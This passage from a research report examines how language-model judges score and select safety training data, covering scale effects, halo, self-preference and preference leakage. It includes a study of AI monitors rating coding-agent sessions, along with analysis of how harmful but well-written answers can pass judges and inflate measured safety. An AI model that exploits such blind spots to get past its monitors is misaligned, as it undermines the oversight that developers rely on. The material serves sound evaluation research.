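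The longer prompt also looks less attractive when both kinds of error are counted. It cut wrong acceptances from about 330 to 249 but raised wrong rejections from about 76 to 226. For safety data, this may be a good tradeoff when the pool is large, since one harmful example in the training set is usually worse than a few missing good ones, but not if the wrongly rejected examples are concentrated in a rare category.

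Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the judges rate sentences for toxicity on four scales, then converted the ratings to a range of 1 to 7. Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Most of this came from a scale of −3 to 3, perhaps because judges treat zero as neutral when it is meant to be the middle of the toxicity range. Without that scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points.

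Judges can use the same scale quite differently. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated 2,904 records of AI coding sessions for the severity of a failure, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and Claude models lower ones. In one session, an agent put a website token in a configuration file after correctly noting that this type of token is public by design. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored this 1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored it 3 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7. The reference score was 2, though it came from a pipeline of language models that Apollo Research had checked by hand on 100 cases.

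A filter that removes everything at 5 or above would keep that session under two of these judges and discard it under the third. Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping a fixed share of the pool instead of everything past a fixed score, because a uniformly harsh judge still produces the same ranking. This works only if few examples tie at the cut-off, and it doesn't help when a judge is harsh about some kinds of failure and mild about others, as several of Apollo Research's judges were.

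### Ways to break the ties

Judges don't use all of a longer scale, which limits it as a remedy for ties at the top. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges use several scoring formats to rate 15,406 answers to 4,000 general prompts. They compared the answers selected using each format with GPT-4's scores. Random choice would have picked an answer that GPT-4 ranked first or tied for first 36% of the time.

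| Format | Prompts where the best score was tied | Effective levels | Prompts where the choice matched GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | about 2 | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 3–4 | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 7–10 | 54–62% |
| Every pair compared | 4–10% | 14–28 | 38–54% |

*Ranges cover the three judges. Effective levels are one divided by the chance that two random answers get the same score.*

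On the scale from 0 to 100, the judges used at most 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five. By either of the paper's two measures, the scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. That is still two to three times as many as the scale from 1 to 5 provided, at no extra cost. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ratings, finer scales reduced the average error from 0.55 to 0.44 points. This may exaggerate the benefit, because their human labels were averages of ratings from ten or more people, and a whole number from 1 to 7 can rarely match such an average exactly.

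Another option is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. Suppose a judge gives one example a 95% chance of a 10 and a 5% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of a 10, a 30% chance of a 9 and a 10% chance of an 8. Both get a 10 if the judge outputs its most probable score, but their averages are 9.95 and 9.5. Gondara and colleagues note that averaging would make even a short scale effectively continuous, and that their findings apply only to judges that output the most probable score. The developer needs access to the probabilities, and two examples will still tie if the judge gives both a 100% chance of a 10. Averaging also retains any bias, so a slightly higher average may only reflect a style that the judge slightly favours.

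Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different models consistently beat running one model several times, since repeated runs cancel random error but not bias. The averages are fractional, so they also separate examples to which a single judge would give the same score. However, averaging improved the ranking only slightly for strong judges. The best single model had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, and the best group of three reached 0.92, even though Apollo Research picked that group after seeing the results.

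An easier change is to show the judge an answer that deserves full marks. Li and colleagues found that this brought judges' scores closer to those of human annotators, including the scores from DeepSeek-V3, which had given so many fives. A safety developer would need such an answer for each prompt, or at least for each category.

Evidence is mixed on whether comparing answers in pairs leads to better selection than scoring them individually. In Landesberg's main test, a judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Selecting answers by these scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised that share from 21% to 61%. But in Gondara and colleagues' experiment, comparing every pair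 nearly eliminated ties and still led to worse selections than scoring each answer from 0 to 100.

Position bias explains at least part of this. Gondara and colleagues showed each pair only once, always with the earlier-listed answer first. With four answers, one judge chose the last-listed in 45% of cases and another chose the first-listed in 68%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Fewer ties are useful only if the new distinctions reflect quality, and here many reflected the order of the list. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but doubles the number of comparisons.

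Comparison suits preference pairs better than a dataset like STAR-1. Landesberg compared answers to the same prompt, as did Gondara and colleagues. STAR-1 has only one answer per prompt, so a judge would have to compare answers to different prompts, such as a refusal to help with fraud and a reply about self-harm. STAR-1 also has too many possible pairs, about 839 million in the full pool and 2.8 million among the 2,368 examples that survived selection, so a developer could compare each of those 2,368 with only a few others.

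It is not yet clear how much this affects the trained model. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the examples that each format selected and had four graders compare the results. Selection often beat a random baseline, but no format beat another under more than one grader, even though the formats chose very different examples. In the smallest training sets, which had 400 examples each, two formats' selections overlapped by only 2% on average. The accept-or-reject format scored below the 1-to-5 scale in all 12 comparisons, but the margins were too small for the experiment to confirm a difference.

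Those 400 examples were 2.6% of the pool, close to the share in the calculation above, yet ties did not seem to matter. Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections could have produced the same improvement. They tested general chat answers and did not measure safety. For safety, a few harmful examples with top scores could matter more than a small difference in average quality.

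## Do the judge's separate criteria measure separate things?

STAR-1 requires a perfect score on three criteria, but these are three separate checks only if each criterion can catch faults that the others miss. Rubrics generally rest on this assumption. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric partly by its division into "mutually independent units".

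Dimension collapse, which some papers call factor collapse, occurs when scores on criteria meant to be distinct rise and fall together as if they were a single score. A likely cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. A teacher who likes an essay's argument may mark its spelling too generously. Similarly, a language model judge might give an answer full marks for safety because it is fluent and well organised.

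Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found signs that GPT-3.5 confused its criteria when scoring summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most of the correlations between its scores on different criteria were well above those in human experts' scores. When it explained a score on one criterion, it sometimes used points that belonged to another.

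### Five criteria on a chat benchmark

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chat questions. Each judge compared a model's answer with a reference model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, giving one of five verdicts for each criterion, from much worse to much better. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that question and gave an overall verdict on the same scale. It was instructed not to mix the criteria.

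Averaged over the four judges, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, where 1 means that two criteria produce exactly the same order. But the models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125M probably loses to GPT-4 on almost everything, so an accurate judge's scores on different criteria would be strongly correlated too.

Feuer and colleagues also checked whether the overall verdicts followed from the criterion scores. They fitted the equation

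$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight for that criterion that best fits all the comparisons, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains. The share of the variance in verdicts that the criterion scores explain is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

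where $\hat{o}_i$ is the equation's prediction and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. $R^2$ is 1 if the criterion scores determine the verdict exactly, and 0 if they predict it no better than the average does. A more flexible version of the equation, with squares and products of the scores, explained only two to four percentage points more. The table shows what even this version left unexplained.

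| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

These figures probably overstate how far the judges departed from the rubric. The instructions asked them to adapt the weights to each question, but the equation uses the same weights throughout, so even a judge that followed the instructions exactly would leave some variance unexplained. Unreadable replies may also inflate the figures. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B gave no usable scores in 13% to 17% of these comparisons, which the analysis counted as ties. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a figure near 90%.

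Unexplained variance matters most to a developer who selects on an overall score, because even a carefully written rubric may barely affect which examples enter the training set. STAR-1 uses only the criterion scores, so correlations between criteria matter more for it. A judge's success at ranking models is little reassurance in either case. After Feuer and colleagues combined the verdicts into a ranking, the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation. Combining hundreds of verdicts hides errors in individual ones, but a developer selects each training example on its own score.

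Safety was the weakest of the five criteria. Some judges scored it less consistently than the other criteria, and GPT-3.5 Turbo left it unscored in 33% of comparisons, compared with 0.1% for correctness. The other three judges left safety unscored about as often as the other criteria. Many chat questions raise no safety issue, so "not applicable" can be a reasonable answer. The study used one chat benchmark and did not test data selection, and judges may well treat safety differently in a pool of harmful prompts.

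### When three checks become one

Suppose that, on each of three criteria, the judge gives the top mark to 20% of a pool, and a developer keeps only the examples with three top marks. If the criteria are independent, $0.2^3$ or 0.8% of the pool passes. If they are identical, 20% passes. The table shows cases in between, assuming the underlying scores follow bell curves and every pair of criteria has the same correlation.

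| Correlation between criteria | Share of the pool that passes | Equivalent number of independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 10.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.93 | 14.0% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.0 |

When the criteria correlate at 0.93, adding the second and third removes only 30% of the examples that passed the first, compared with 96% if the criteria were independent. A developer can check for this overlap by comparing the share of examples that pass all three criteria with the product of the three separate pass rates. Wang and colleagues report only the share that passes all three for STAR-1, so readers can't tell how many independent checks their rule amounts to.

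When a judge's scores for safety, writing and reasoning all reflect one overall impression, the harm depends on what shapes that impression. If it is mainly safety, the writing and reasoning scores are merely redundant. But if it is mainly polished writing or clear reasoning, the safety score measures those qualities instead, and a well-written harmful answer can get full marks.

### Halo in essay scoring

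Criteria can correlate highly without halo. Students who argue well often have good grammar too, so even a rater who made no errors would give correlated scores. Safety data is similar, since a model that misunderstands the policy is likely to reason badly and to give a less safe answer.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate halo from real links of this kind, and fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five competencies. For each judge, the average raw correlation between scores on different competencies was between 0.48 and 0.79.

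Sunkavalli then fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the competency and the severity of the judge. Halo appears in the residuals, which are the gaps between actual and predicted scores. A judge with halo that scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score its argument higher than predicted, so the two residuals are correlated. The correlation averaged 0.264, much lower than the raw correlations, and ranged from 0.15 for two Claude Sonnet models to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

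When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays as human raters, on the same traits, the median judge showed less residual halo than either human rater. On one set of essays the median was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On another it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge's residual halo exceeded that of the more halo-prone person on either set. The planned comparison had made the judges look worse than trained people, whose residual halo averaged 0.148, but those people had scored different essays, in English and on different criteria.

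The audit doesn't establish that judges have less halo than people. Sunkavalli ran the matched comparison only after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved. The measure is also unstable. The human raters' figures rose from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 when the judges were added to the statistical model, although the people's scores hadn't changed. The audit therefore gives no credible sign that halo is worse in language models than in trained raters. But correlated errors weaken a rule that demands three top marks just as much, whether or not people make them too.

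### What consistency statistics measure

The finding that judges scored safety less consistently has a related weakness. Feuer and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when models that score well on one question tend to score well on the others. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examined KR-20, the equivalent for yes-or-no verdicts. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers to science questions against a list of ten elements. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known in advance.

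On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge was wrong 4.7% of the time, and its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.522, compared with 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A low KR-20 may therefore come from similar answers rather than a poor judge.

Zhu notes that Feuer and colleagues compared judges on a single benchmark, so the answers being judged can't explain differences between the judges. The answers could still explain differences between criteria. If most models behave safely on ordinary chat questions, they differ little in safety, and this alone could lower alpha for the safety scores.

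Zhu recommends checking the judge's verdicts against known correct ones and reporting error rates for each rubric item. Haiku marked 10.4% of the elements missing from an answer as present, but only 0.1% of those present as missing. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few items might have prevented many of the errors.

### One criterion at a time

A developer can send each criterion in a separate request, so that the judge doesn't see its other scores when it writes each one. Sunkavalli tested this on six of the cheaper judges. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Feuer and colleagues found that separate scoring changed the scores dramatically but largely preserved the ranking of models. They tested correctness, conciseness and style, but not safety.

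It is less clear whether separate scoring is also more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared separate scoring with scoring the whole rubric at once, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-labelled data. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods' accuracy was within five percentage points. Another 7 were inconclusive, and 4 showed a significant difference. Scoring the whole rubric at once made Luna and Gemini about 6 points more accurate on essays by English learners. Separate scoring was more accurate by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions, and by 4.5 points for Gemini on an assistant's replies. Only the two essay results remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

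Separate requests cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, even though the judges needed almost five times as many requests. The share of verdicts that changed was 4 to 10 percentage points higher after switching methods than after rerunning the judge. The two methods could therefore select noticeably different examples even when their accuracy is similar.

Accuracy may be the wrong measure here, because human labels can have a halo too. In HelpSteer2, one of the nine sets, the labels for correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94, so a judge that merged the two would lose little accuracy. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge's errors on different criteria coincide. If they do, three criteria protect little better than one, as with SafeChain's five checks. For a rule that requires top marks on every criterion, scoring each one in a separate request looks worth the extra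 computation, though the halo that remained in Sunkavalli's test suggests that this won't make the criteria fully independent.

### What a test on safety data would need

The closest evidence on safety data comes from *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each of GPT-4o mini's answers to 356 prompts, including whether the answer refused, was safe, was helpful and gave enough warnings. Vishnubhotla and colleagues then checked whether translating the prompts and answers into five other languages changed the verdicts.

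Consistency varied by criterion and by type of harm. On prompts about violence, crime and similar subjects, all six judges were highly consistent about refusals, but most were inconsistent about cultural sensitivity. On prompts about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, high agreement was sometimes misleading. Command-A's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because nearly all its verdicts were the same. The differences between criteria suggest that the judges don't merge the six criteria into one. However, the study measured how stable each criterion was and didn't test whether one influences another.

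Correlations alone can't show whether a judge's criteria measure separate things, because even an error-free judge's scores would be correlated. For example, a refusal of a harmful request is usually safe and usually gives the user little help. To avoid this problem, Hu and colleagues designed 18 kinds of controlled edit, such as reordering sentences to damage coherence or contradicting a fact in the source. Each was meant to lower the score on one criterion, and on any broader criterion that includes it, without changing unrelated scores. Even GPT-4 lowered scores that should have stayed the same.

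A test also has to check that the right score changes after a relevant edit, because a judge that gives every example the same score would pass a test that used only irrelevant edits. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on both kinds of edit, mainly in judging whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges correctly kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it more confident.

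For a rubric like STAR-1's, a developer could start with examples that have top marks on every criterion and make them worse on one criterion at a time. Citing an irrelevant rule should lower only the policy relevancy score, and adding a step that doesn't follow should lower only the reasoning accuracy score. Safety is harder to isolate. If the developer adds a harmful detail to the answer but the reasoning still argues for refusal, the two no longer match, and the reasoning accuracy score should fall too. The developer would have to edit both the answer and the reasoning, and people would need to confirm that only safety had become worse.

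The test set should also contain naturally occurring examples of mixed quality, such as muddled reasoning that ends in a safe refusal, with human labels for each criterion. The developer could then score every example with the criteria together and again in separate requests, and count how often errors on different criteria fall on the same example. Nobody appears to have done this for a pool of safety training data. The most useful result would be the safety score for a harmful answer with excellent reasoning, because only the safety criterion can keep that example out of the training set.

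## Does a judge favour text written by itself or a related model?

A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own text higher than equally good text from another source. A high score for its own text doesn't establish self-preference, because a strong model's answers may deserve high scores.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons. Most of that preference reflected the quality of its answers rather than bias, since the other seven judges also ranked them about second on average.

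### Separating preference from quality

One way to control for quality is to compare the judge's verdicts with a reference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had models choose between their own answer and another model's, in both orders. For the reference they combined the verdicts of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs. Their measure is

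$$\text{bias} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{reference}}$$

where $w_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of comparisons that the judge awards to itself, and $w_{\text{reference}}$ is the share that the reference awards to it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with a Llama model, but the reference awarded it 54.5%, so it slightly underrated its own answers. Small models appeared far more biased. The score was 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

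The large bias scores for small models may have little to do with authorship. If a very weak model's answers should win 8% of comparisons, but the model picks winners at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time. That gives it a bias score of 42 points even though it has no preference for its own text.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this problem. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer, and recorded how likely the judge was to choose its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and recorded how likely the judge was to choose that one. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. Across 37,448 pairs, 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier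 methods measured remained.

The control also changed which models looked biased. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, a difference of 23.3 points. The 70B result rests on 58 questions, because larger models get fewer wrong. Still, the results suggest that some capable judges have a real preference for their own answers, and that much of the apparent bias in small ones was poor judgment.

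A third approach compares only answers of similar quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 models' answers to 100 questions and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often the model chose its own answer in both orders. As a baseline, they counted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

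Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of cases, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. A judge that disfavours its own text is also biased, and would make that text rarer in a training set.

Subtracting the baseline does not remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever style it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them will still appear to favour itself. The quality matching is also approximate, since GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5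 Pro's scores for the same answer were within 0.25 points of each other only 48% of the time.

The newest models tested are those in Ansari and colleagues' study, and all eight favoured their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answers 1.22 places higher than the average rank the other seven judges gave them, out of a possible seven places. The gap ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

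Random judging could explain the Qwen result but not the GPT-5.6 Sol one. The win rates in the paper imply that Qwen ranked its own answers at about 6.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 7.0. Random ranking would give an average of 4.5, so some randomness would move a weak model's answers up the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 and the other judges ranked them at about 4.7, so its verdicts are much too favourable to be random. They could still reflect a different standard for a good medical answer, and doctors have not yet finished the review that would show which rankings are right.

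Unlike some other recent studies, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference on any criterion across ten judges once its statistical model accounts for quality, though the judges differed considerably. A developer therefore can't assume the size or direction of the bias and has to test the particular judge on the kind of text it will select.

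### Recognition, familiarity and style

Evidence is mixed on the most intuitive explanation, that a judge favours its own writing because it recognises it. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of data, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries. Ansari and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by putting the author's name on every answer. If recognition caused the bias, this should have strengthened it, but the average advantage fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

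A judge may also favour text from itself or a related model because the wording is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each successive word. A model's own text has low perplexity for that model almost by definition, and text from a related model often does too.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own model family, using four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge scored its own answers. The study compared the support that the same family's answers received from different judges, and found that Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, with an average of 6.7 across all four families. The simplest measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than other families, made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi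 unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers.

Judges gave each word or word fragment in their own family's text an average probability of about 50%, compared with 25% in other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues added how predictable the text was to the judge to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%. This drop doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of the bias, because predictable text may also have other qualities that raise its score. A causal test would have to change how predictable the wording is without changing the quality.

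Shared style is the third possible explanation. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style. This reduced the bias from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. Because the content barely changed, this suggests that much of the bias depends on how an answer is written. But rewriting changes familiarity as well as style, so the experiment can't separate the two. The distinction matters less to a developer, because both explanations imply that hiding the author's name will do little.

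### Preference leakage

A grader can also favour a model trained on text the grader wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the model that writes the training data can be related to the model that later evaluates the result. They can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (through further training of the same model or through training on its output), or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT. The paper calls the evaluating model a judge, but this report calls it a grader because it scores trained models.

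Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used the pretrained versions of both, which had not been through instruction training and so had not learned from another model's answers at that stage. The three models that wrote the answers then compared the resulting "student" models in pairs on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

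For students $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii} - \bar{w}_i}{\bar{w}_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - \bar{w}_j}{\bar{w}_j}\right)$$

where $w_{ii}$ is student $i$'s win rate when its own teacher grades it, and $\bar{w}_i$ is the average of its win rates under the two teachers. If the students are otherwise evenly matched, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other.

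With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score averaged 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it averaged 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. Those two graders could still be biased, because the score measures only how much they disagree, and any preference they share for the same style cancels out.

The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. The table shows results for the Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini data.

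| Relationship between the data's author and the grader | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the grader's answers, same prompts reused | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Author trained on the grader's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

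Inheritance mattered almost as much as being the same model. A fine-tuned Mistral model wrote the data in the inheritance tests, so a developer checking only the model names would have seen no connection to GPT-4o or Gemini.

Mixing in human-written data or text from other models reduced the effect roughly in proportion, but some of it remained however small the share of related data. The smallest student models showed the most leakage, perhaps because they learn repeated surface features more easily than content. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on subjective ones such as writing.

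The judges didn't seem to recognise their own student models' writing. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify it, they were right 30% to 53% of the time, about as often as guessing. But a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the teacher models had left detectable traces in their students' writing. Removing distinctive style from the answers reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

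These experiments used general chat questions, and the main score did not use human labels. They show that two graders disagree, each favouring its own student, but not how much better either student really is. Li and colleagues also did not measure whether a grader is more likely to call a related student's harmful answers safe.

### Judges that inherit a teacher's preferences

A judge from another company may still not be independent, because developers often train small judges on a large model's verdicts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B as a judge on GPT-4's labels and written explanations, and a second copy on GPT-3.5's labels and explanations for the same answers. Their main test used pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written a flawed answer and another model had written a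 better one.

The GPT-4-trained judge identified the better answer 18.2% of the time, and the GPT-3.5-trained judge 26.9%. With a different training set, the figures were 25.3% and 31.4%. Both judges did much worse than chance, which isn't surprising for answers designed to mislead, so only the gap between them is evidence of an inherited preference. The GPT-4-trained judge was slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons, so a developer who chose between the two on that basis would pick the one more biased towards GPT-4.

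Liu and colleagues then kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same label. The gap shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0 with one training set but grew slightly with the other. Since the labels were now identical, at least part of the preference must have come from the explanations. In one explanation, GPT-4 praised depth and extensive citations, which are common in its own answers.

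Training data from other sources may weaken the bias. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on general question-and-answer data, then had them compare summaries of 100 news articles. They measured the bias as the average preference for Llama's summaries minus that for all other summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
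|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| Answers from one Llama model | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Answers from several models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| Human answers | −0.013 | 0.060 |

*Ranges cover different sizes of the models that wrote the data.*

Training on human data reduced the score most, but this is weak evidence that it removes the bias. Schaffelder and Gatt didn't control for the quality of the summaries. The Llama summaries also came from the original models, so after fine-tuning the judges were no longer comparing their own text with someone else's. And the 8B judge trained on human answers chose each source, including the human authors, about half the time, so it may have lost either its bias or its ability to tell good summaries from bad ones.

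### Who wrote, selected and graded the data

Self-preference can change how candidates for a training set are ranked only if they differ in authorship or in how closely they resemble the judge's own writing. If a pool mixes answers from several models, a judge that favours one model will raise that model's share of the selected data, and a strict threshold will magnify the effect. If one model wrote every answer, a uniform preference for that model raises all the scores together, which can let more examples past a fixed threshold but doesn't change their ranking.

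STAR-1 is close to the second case. DeepSeek-R1 wrote every answer in the pool, so GPT-4o, the judge, had none of its own to favour. Llama Guard did the grading. GPT-4o could still have favoured DeepSeek-R1 answers that resembled its own, but nobody has measured this.

The roles overlap more in the harmless examples that Wang and colleagues added, because GPT-4o both wrote the prompts and judged the answers. Another model wrote the answers, so this isn't self-preference in the strict sense. But if GPT-4o wrote a request that was less harmless than intended, it might make the same mistake when judging and give full marks to an answer that complies.

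SafeChain used Llama models at every stage. The answering model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Llama Guard, which was both judge and grader, is also a fine-tuned Llama model, as were some of the models that Jiang and colleagues trained. Llama Guard labels one answer at a time and doesn't choose between authors, so findings from paired comparisons may not apply to it. The clearer problem is that the same model was used for both judging and grading.

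### When the judge is also the grader

Using the same model to select training data and to grade the trained model can make the selected data look better than it is, even if the judge has no self-preference. Suppose the judge recognises most unsafe answers but misses those that apologise before complying. The missed answers stay in the training set, the trained model learns from them, and the judge misses the same fault when it grades that model's answers.

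The hypothetical figures below compare a model trained on a random baseline with one trained on a selected set.

| Answers to harmful prompts | Random baseline | Selected set |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, and the judge recognises it | 15% | 5% |
| Unsafe, but the judge misses it | 5% | 9% |
| Safety rate according to the judge | 85% | 95% |
| True safety rate | 80% | 86% |

Selection produced a true improvement of 6 points in this example, but the shared grader measures an improvement of 10. An accurate independent grader would measure 6. If selection had increased the hidden faults further, the shared grader could have measured an improvement when the model had become less safe.

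The closest experiment is also by Li and colleagues, who first trained Mistral on human-written data, then had GPT-4o and Gemini each label which of two answers to a prompt was better. Neither model wrote any of the answers. The researchers trained one student on each set of preference pairs, and GPT-4o and Gemini graded the students. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the graders had written the training answers. For evenly matched students, 5.2% means a student wins about 53% of the time under the grader that labelled its training pairs and 47% under the other. This suggests that a grader favours a student less when it only chose the student's training answers than when it wrote them, at least for preference pairs and general chat. The 5.2% isn't an estimate for STAR-1 or SafeChain, which used fine-tuning on selected examples and measured safety.

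An independent grader may be less accurate. Jiang and colleagues chose Llama Guard because it matched human labels more often than three alternatives did. The next best, a classifier from HarmBench, was about 7 percentage points less accurate. A grader's errors also distort the comparison when they are unrelated to the judge's. If a grader mislabels 10% of safe answers and 10% of unsafe ones at random, a true improvement of 6 points will appear as 4.8. A smaller improvement under a second grader therefore doesn't prove that the first shared a bias with the judge. The most useful answers to check by hand are the ones the two graders disagree on, especially if disagreements are more common for the selected set than for the random baseline.

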